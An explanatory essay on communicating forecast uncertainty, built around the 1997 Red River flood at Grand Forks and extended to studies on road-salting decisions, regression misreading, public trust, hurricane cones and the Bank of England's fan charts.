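The Red River of the North runs through very flat country into Canada and often floods in spring when the snow melts. On 27 February 1997 the weather service issued an outlook for East Grand Forks, which faces Grand Forks across the river. The service forecast a crest, or highest level, of 47.5 feet if no more rain or snow fell and 49 feet if a normal amount fell. The record, set in 1979, was 48.8 feet.

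The river crested at 54.35 feet. MPR News' *Lessons from the flood* (2007) reports that the flood forced most of the 60,000 people in the two cities out of their homes, and that some of them spray-painted obscene remarks about "49 feet" on what was left of their houses. Nobody died as a direct result of the flood, but the National Weather Service's *Executive Summary* of its investigation puts the damage around the two cities at about $3.6 billion.

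To make the outlook, hydrologists ran a computer model 60 days ahead from the current snow, soil and river conditions. They ran it with no precipitation and with normal precipitation, assuming a normal spring warm-up both times, according to the National Weather Service's *Forecasting Methodology*. They did not run it with above-normal precipitation.

The 49-foot figure was therefore one scenario, not an average. Average precipitation produces the average crest only if every extra inch of rain raises the river by the same amount. But soaked ground absorbs less of each extra inch, and a river that has spread across a plain needs more water to rise another foot.

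The higher figure, which assumed normal precipitation, had worked more like a rough median. The service issued 12 such outlooks for East Grand Forks between 1980 and 1997, and the river reached or passed the higher figure in six of those years. In the 11 years before the 1997 flood, the crest averaged 1.7 feet below that figure.

A blizzard on 5 and 6 April then brought one to three inches of precipitation, which was already more than normal. The condition behind the 49-foot figure no longer held, so the National Weather Service stopped mentioning it, but repeated the figure for another week while working out what the blizzard had changed. The service's timeline shows how the forecast then rose.

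| Date and time | River level (feet) | Forecast crest (feet) |
|---|---|---|
| 6 April, 1:30 pm | 35.7 (estimated) | 49 |
| 14 April, 4:30 pm | 43.7 | 50 |
| 16 April, 4:20 pm | 48.4 | 50 to 50.5 |
| 17 April, 9:25 pm | 50.9 | 51.5 to 52 |
| 18 April, 9:05 am | 52.0 | 53 |
| 18 April, 7:50 pm | 52.6 | 54 |

The people fighting the flood responded by adding "just one more foot" to the emergency levees, according to the National Weather Service's *Service Delivery*. By the time they knew this would not be enough, they could no longer move workers and materials to protect critical buildings or neighbourhoods on higher ground.

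A forecast of the mean shouldn't climb in predictable steps like this. If $m_t$ is the mean of the crest given everything known at time *t*, then

$$\mathbb{E}[m_{t+1}\mid \text{information at time } t]=m_t,$$

so revisions should average zero. Four rises in a row can be bad luck. In this case, though, they had a common cause, which was that forecasters were slowly realising that their method of converting the river's flow into a level did not work for a flood this large.

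### How people read the number

The service qualified its outlook in words but gave no numerical measure of uncertainty. Many users assumed that 47.5 and 49 feet were the lowest and highest levels to expect, but the crest had landed between the two forecast figures in only 5 of the 12 outlooks. The 1.5-foot gap in 1997 was the smallest in the record. The gap showed only how much normal precipitation would add, so a small gap did not mean that the forecast was precise.

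On 8 April 1997, the *Grand Forks Herald* told readers that experts were forecasting "a maximum 49-foot crest". The political scientist Roger Pielke interviewed local decision makers that May, and Oceanography in the 21st Century's *El Niño Policy Issues* quotes his findings. Some decision makers had treated 49 feet as a maximum and others as an exact prediction. Those who expected some error put it at anywhere from 1 to 6 feet.

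City officials added a three-foot margin to the forecast of 49 feet and prepared for 52, according to the National Research Council's *Communicating Uncertainties in Weather and Climate Information* (2003). They had some reason to trust the forecast, because the service had also predicted 49 feet in 1979 and was wrong by only 0.2 feet. The cities had survived that flood and come through high water in 1996 without damage, so a forecast barely above the old record made many people feel ready.

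A much vaguer warning may have worked better. At a press conference on 18 March, a weather service official told residents to expect "more water than you've ever seen before", and flood insurance sales rose sharply afterwards. The remark may not have caused the rise, but the timing suggests that people will act on a warning they can compare with their own experience.

### What the past errors could have told the city

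Pielke (1999) found that the service's crest predictions for Grand Forks between 1982 and 1996 missed by an average of 10% of the predicted level. Pielke and Conant (2003) point out in *Best Practices in Prediction for Decision-Making* that this is 4.9 feet for a prediction of 49 feet. The actual miss of 5.35 feet was therefore only slightly worse than usual, and a three-foot margin was smaller than the average error.

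An average error doesn't show how often the river rose above the forecast. If errors followed a bell curve centred on the forecast, an average miss of 4.9 feet would imply a 31% chance of a crest above 52 feet. But in 1985 and 1994, the years of the two largest misses, the river crested about nine feet below the forecast.

The individual errors give a better estimate of the chance of a crest above 52 feet, three feet over the higher 1997 figure of 49. In the 11 earlier outlook years, the river crested more than three feet above the higher figure only once, in 1989, when the excess was 4.3 feet. The next largest excess was 2.2 feet. If the 1997 error was equally likely to rank anywhere among the 12, the chance was between 1 in 12 and 1 in 6. It was probably higher, because none of the earlier 11 floods had come near the flows expected in 1997. As a percentage of the forecast, the 1989 error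 was almost exactly the same as the 1997 error. Applied to 49 feet, it gives a crest of 54.3 feet.

So the service already had the data in February, seven weeks before the levees failed, to estimate a rough distribution. The investigators recommended that the service try to estimate such probabilities from its past outlooks.

The city might have acted differently if it had known the odds. A 1 in 12 chance of losing $3.6 billion is an expected loss of $300 million, and a 1 in 6 chance is an expected loss of $600 million. Those figures would have justified a good deal of extra preparation. The city also had alternatives to a higher levee. Fargo, upstream, gave up certain streets to save the rest of the city, while Grand Forks and East Grand Forks tried to save everything. Households that knew the odds could have bought insurance or moved their belongings.

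But Pielke and Conant accept that nobody can know what the officials would have done. Grand Forks officials had wanted a single number. When investigators later asked forecast users what they would prefer, some wanted a range or a full set of probabilities, and others still wanted one best estimate. Some would take a range only if it was narrow, such as two feet, and some said they would use only the top of it. Todhunter (2011), in *Caveant admonitus ("Let the forewarned beware")*, argues that forecasters and officials were so committed to what seemed most likely that neither group properly considered the worst case. A distribution would have shown them the worst case, but they could still have chosen not to plan for it.

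### The error that a weather ensemble would have missed

The investigators thought ensemble streamflow prediction was the best long-term improvement. Hydrologists start a river model from today's conditions and run it once with the weather of each past year on record. They then rank the resulting crests. With 70 years of weather, for example, the seventh-highest crest has roughly a 10% chance of being reached. The service was already testing the method on the Des Moines River in the spring of 1997, but its runoff model for the Red River was not compatible with the method.

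This would have fixed the most obvious fault in the outlook, the lack of any scenario wetter than normal, but not the largest error. River models calculate flow, in cubic feet per second, and forecasters convert it to a level with a rating curve, which they draw from past measurements of both. At East Grand Forks the measurements went no higher than the 1979 flood, when 82,000 cubic feet per second produced a level of 48.8 feet. On 14 April 1997 the service forecast a peak of 110,000 cubic feet per second, and its software extended the curve beyond the measurements.

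With that extended curve, the simulated flow gave a level about 3.8 feet below the real one. The investigators traced the difference to several causes:

| Cause | Feet |
|---|---|
| Very gentle slope of the river, which makes the level at a given flow depend on whether the river is rising or falling | 2.0 |
| Bridges between the two cities | 0.8 |
| Peak flow that the simulation missed | 0.4 |
| Unexplained | 0.6 |

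An ensemble that varied only the weather would have used the same faulty curve for every simulated flow. All the crests would therefore have been too low, and their spread would not have revealed the error.

Allowing for error in the curve makes an extreme crest much more likely in the forecast. Suppose that uncertainty about the weather gives the crest a standard deviation of two feet around a mean of 49 feet, and that the curve could be wrong by an independent amount with the same standard deviation. Under a normal distribution, the weather alone gives a 7% chance of passing 52 feet, the risk the levees had to cover, and a 0.4% chance of reaching 54.35 feet, the level of the actual disaster. Including error in the curve doubles the first chance to 14% and makes the second about eight times as large, at 3%.

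Forecasters had some evidence about the size of this error. At a flow of 30,000 cubic feet per second, the level at East Grand Forks had varied between 36 and 40 feet, depending on ice, debris and the water downstream. The US Army Corps of Engineers had a different rating curve, from a design study for flood defences, which turned out to be more accurate. The Corps had not sent it to the weather service because it was a draft and they had no reason at the time to think it was better. Even so, seeing two plausible curves disagree would have warned forecasters that neither was reliable at such high flows.

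### What the weather service issues now

The service now publishes probabilities for the Red River each spring. The National Weather Service's *Probabilistic Hydrologic Outlook* (2026), from 12 March, combines that month's conditions with 70 years of past weather. For Grand Forks it gives these levels for the highest crest over the following three months:

| Chance of exceeding the level | 95% | 75% | 50% | 25% | 10% | 5% |
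|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level (feet) | 24.0 | 27.0 | 32.8 | 39.0 | 43.5 | 47.4 |

The median of 32.8 feet is well below the 46 feet at which major flooding starts, but the outlook gives major flooding a 6% chance. The distribution is also wider above the median than below it, with the 5% level 14.6 feet above and the 95% level 8.8 feet below. An outlook in the 1997 format would not have shown the chance of major flooding or the uneven spread.

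Two of the old weaknesses remain. According to the National Weather Service's *2026 Spring Flood and Water Resources Outlook* (2026), the probabilities leave out the effects of ice, so the river could go higher than they suggest. Also, 70 past years are too few to describe the far tail, because a once-in-a-century spring has about an even chance of not appearing in the record.

The Grand Forks office still issues single-number forecasts up to seven days ahead of a flood. Since 2022 the National Weather Service has also had a graphic that shows the range of likely river levels over ten days. Its designers drew on a two-year study with focus groups and surveys of professionals and residents, according to the service's *Implementation of the Short Range River Forecast Uncertainty Graphic* (2022). The ensemble system behind the graphic uses weather forecasts as well as past weather. According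 to the service's *Upgrade of the Hydrologic Ensemble Forecast Service (HEFS) to version 1.1* (2026), an upgraded version was due to be running at all 13 of the country's river forecast centres by 15 June 2026.

An experimental public map also uses these ensembles. Users choose a period and a probability, such as ten days and 50%, and the map colours each river gauge by the worst flooding that is at least that likely. But a gauge stays green if no single day reaches the chosen probability, according to NOAA's *Hydrologic Ensemble Forecast System (HEFS)*. If a one-day flood is certain to happen within the ten days but is equally likely on each of them, each day has only a 10% chance and the gauge is green. The epidemic chart that never showed a peak had the same problem. The forecasters could avoid it by counting the simulated futures in which the river floods on at least one day.

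Local news often reduces the distribution to one number. KNOX, a Grand Forks radio station, once reported that forecasters expected the river to "top out" at around 38.5 feet, and then explained that this was "the 50-50 mark". MPR News' *Forecasters project major Red River flooding* (2009) reported that the March 2009 outlook gave the river a 50% chance of reaching 38.6 feet at Fargo. The river then rose to a record of nearly 41 feet.

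Planning for the upper part of the distribution usually leads to some unneeded preparation, because the high crest usually doesn't come. High Plains Reader's *What Flood* describes a year when forecasters had warned that the Red River could pass 40 feet. It peaked at a little over 33, so the costly preparations, including the sandbags, were less necessary than expected. A city that prepares every year for a level with a 10% chance of being exceeded will find its highest defences unnecessary in about nine years out of ten.

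### Experiments with stated uncertainty

One flood can't show whether people generally decide better with probabilities, because we can't see what they would have done with a different forecast. The psychologists Susan Joslyn and Jared LeClerc ran a controlled comparison in *Uncertainty Forecasts Improve Weather-Related Decisions and Attenuate the Effects of Forecast Error* (2012). In three experiments, volunteers played the manager of a road maintenance company. They saw a forecast of the overnight low temperature and decided whether to pay for salting the roads or risk a larger penalty if the roads froze. Some saw only the temperature, while others also saw an estimate of the uncertainty, advice on whether to salt, or both.

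A manager in this task needs more than the forecast temperature to decide whether to salt the road. If salting costs $1,000 and an icy road costs $6,000, the manager should salt whenever the chance of freezing is above one in six. Suppose the forecast low is 35°F, three degrees above freezing. If forecast errors have a standard deviation of two degrees, the chance of freezing is 7% and salting is a waste of money. If the standard deviation is four degrees, the chance is 23% and the manager should salt.

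Volunteers who saw the uncertainty estimate salted the roads more often when they should have and less often when they did not need to. They also trusted the forecasts more. When Joslyn and LeClerc made the forecasts less accurate, volunteers who saw only the temperature became reluctant to act, but this effect was weaker among those who also saw the uncertainty. Advice did not improve decisions by itself, but combining it with the uncertainty estimate gave the best results.

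That last result matters for Grand Forks, where some officials wanted a range and others wanted a single number. A forecaster could give both by stating the probabilities and the flood level to prepare for at a given tolerance for risk. But the benefit may not be the same size for a mayor as it was for the volunteers, who made small, repeated decisions with known costs. A mayor may face only one record flood in a career, with no practice and no agreed estimate of what losing a neighbourhood would cost.

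### Experts who see only the precision of the average

People trained in statistics can still ignore the spread. In *The Illusion of Predictability* (2012), Emre Soyer and Robin Hogarth showed 257 academic economists the results of a linear regression, which estimates how an outcome changes on average with some input, and asked them about the outcome for one individual.

In one version, each extra unit of input raised the outcome by about one unit on average, and individual outcomes varied around that average with a standard deviation of 29. The economists had to give the smallest input that would make a positive outcome 95% likely. A normal variable falls more than 1.645 standard deviations below its mean only 5% of the time, so the input has to be about

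$$1.645\times 29\approx 48.$$

When economists saw the results in the usual journal format, 72% gave an answer below 10. They apparently treated the study's very precise estimate of the average effect as if it made individual outcomes predictable too. Adding a graph to the statistics did not help. Economists who saw only the graph, which showed the scatter of individual outcomes, were much more accurate.

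Sam Zhang and colleagues found a similar mistake in other professions in *An Illusion of Predictability in Scientific Results* (2023). In three randomised experiments, medical professionals, data scientists and university faculty looked at charts of scientific findings. The charts showed the uncertainty in each group's average, how much individuals varied, or both. People who saw only the uncertainty in the averages tended to overestimate the size of the treatment's effect. Those who saw both judged it more accurately, and on average their other impressions of the research did not change.

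The mistake is easy to make because the two kinds of error bar can differ greatly in length. In a trial with 400 people in each group, the standard deviation of individual results is 20 times the standard error of the group's average. If a treatment raises the average score by a quarter of a standard deviation, the gap between the two averages is about 3.5 times the standard error of that gap, which looks decisive on a chart. But a randomly chosen treated person has only a 57% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen untreated one.

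These experiments measured understanding rather than decisions, so the road-salting task is stronger evidence on whether seeing the spread helps people act better. The experiments do show that forecasters can't rely on expert readers to work out the spread for themselves.

### Does admitting uncertainty cost trust?

Forecasters sometimes leave out uncertainty because they fear losing people's trust. In 2020 Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues tested this fear in *The Effects of Communicating Uncertainty on Public Trust in Facts and Numbers*, using five experiments, one of them on the BBC News website, with 5,780 participants in total. People noticed the stated uncertainty, but their trust in the numbers and in the source fell only slightly. Most of the fall came from uncertainty stated in words, while numerical ranges reduced trust very little.

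Abel Gustafson and Ronald Rice reached a compatible conclusion in *A Review of the Effects of Uncertainty in Public Science Communication*, also from 2020, which covered 48 experiments. Telling people that scientists disagreed often had bad effects on their attitudes, while giving them error ranges or probabilities had either good effects or none.

Most such studies ask about trust right after people read a statement, before they know whether it was right. Trust is harder for a weather service to keep after a forecast turns out wrong. The residents of Grand Forks lost faith in a forecast that had seemed exact. If the service had published a 10% chance of 54 feet, it could at least have pointed to that afterwards. Joslyn and LeClerc's result with less accurate forecasts suggests that this would help, although a frozen road in a laboratory experiment matters much less to people than a ruined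 house.

### Hurricane cones

A picture of uncertainty can also mislead people. The US National Hurricane Center's best-known map shows a cone that widens along a storm's forecast path. Forecasters have traditionally based the cone's width on their errors over the previous five years, so that the storm's centre stays inside it about two thirds of the time. The cone does not show how large the storm is or where it will do damage, and strong winds and flooding often reach well outside it.

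In *Misinterpretations of the "Cone of Uncertainty" in Florida during the 2004 Hurricane Season* (2007), Kenneth Broad and colleagues described how Florida residents read the map. Some people focused on the line down the middle and paid too little attention to the rest of the cone. Others thought that anywhere outside the cone was safe. In August 2004, the line for Hurricane Charley pointed to Tampa, so many people were surprised when the storm turned towards Punta Gorda, even though Punta Gorda had been inside the cone.

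*Effects of Ensemble and Summary Displays on Interpretations of Geospatial Uncertainty Data* (Lace Padilla and colleagues, 2017) compared the cone with a set of possible tracks. People who saw the cone were more likely to think, mistakenly, that the storm would grow as it moved. But people who saw the tracks expected more damage at a place if one of the lines happened to run through it, even though another set of simulations could easily have put that line somewhere else.

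These studies are good evidence against particular drawings, but weaker evidence for hiding the uncertainty. The people in Florida who looked only at the central line made the same mistake as the people in Grand Forks who had only a single number. Most residents need to know the chance of dangerous wind or water where they live, and a forecaster can give them that as a percentage, without a shape to interpret.

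### The Bank of England's fan charts

The strongest official case against publishing a distribution comes from economics. For years the Bank of England showed its inflation and growth forecasts as fan charts, with shaded bands spreading out from a central path. According to MNI's *Bernanke Review Tells BOE To Shift To Scenario Analysis*, the path was the mode, or most likely outcome. The bands showed the probabilities around it. In 2023 the Bank asked Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, to review its forecasting.

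Bernanke (2024), in *Forecasting for monetary policy making and communication at the Bank of England*, advised the Bank to drop its fan charts. His reasons, reproduced in Climate Econometrics' *The Bernanke Review Overview and Data*, were that the charts had "weak conceptual foundations", that the public paid them little attention, and that they conveyed little the Bank could not communicate more directly. He also advised the Bank to stop publishing its mean forecasts in their existing form and to describe the risks in words instead, so he was not recommending a return to the average.

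Some of this criticism applies to how the Bank built its charts. It calculated them for particular paths of interest rates, such as the one financial markets expected. The probabilities therefore applied only if rates followed that path, which the Bank's own policymakers might not intend, so a household could not read from them the overall chance that inflation would exceed 4%. A smooth fan around one central path also poorly represents a future that depends on a single large event. If a war might either end soon or cut off energy supplies for a year, the likely outcomes form two groups.

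The objection that few people looked at the charts is less convincing, because a pension fund or a bank may need the probabilities even if the general public ignores them. Fan charts are still a convenient way to show the risks around a central forecast when the economy is stable. Replacing numbers with words also has a drawback, since van der Bles and colleagues found that verbal statements of uncertainty reduced trust more than numerical ones did.

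The Bank of England (2024) welcomed the review, and MNI reported that the Bank would accept all 12 of Bernanke's recommendations. King's College London's *A new e-book collects leading economists' reactions to the Bernanke Review* lists surprise and regret at the "serious deficiencies" Bernanke found in the Bank's forecasting infrastructure as the first theme of the responses. These deficiencies are a separate reason for caution about the Bank's fan charts, because the probabilities can be no better than the models and judgements behind them.

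By 2026 the Bank of England relied much more on scenarios. In February it still published a central forecast. In April, when conflict in the Middle East had made energy prices very hard to predict, its *Monetary Policy Report* (2026) set out three scenarios. Taylor (2026), a member of the committee that sets interest rates, noted in the speech *Central reservations* that the April report had no central forecast.

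Scenarios can show how different events would affect prices, which a fan chart can't. But the Grand Forks outlook was also a set of scenarios, and people there turned two of them into a minimum and a maximum. Readers could easily do the same with the Bank's highest and lowest paths for inflation. They would have less reason to if each scenario came with a rough probability. For example, if the Bank gave the worst of the three a 10% chance, a company that would fail only in that scenario could use that figure, rather than a guess, to decide whether to pay for protection against it.
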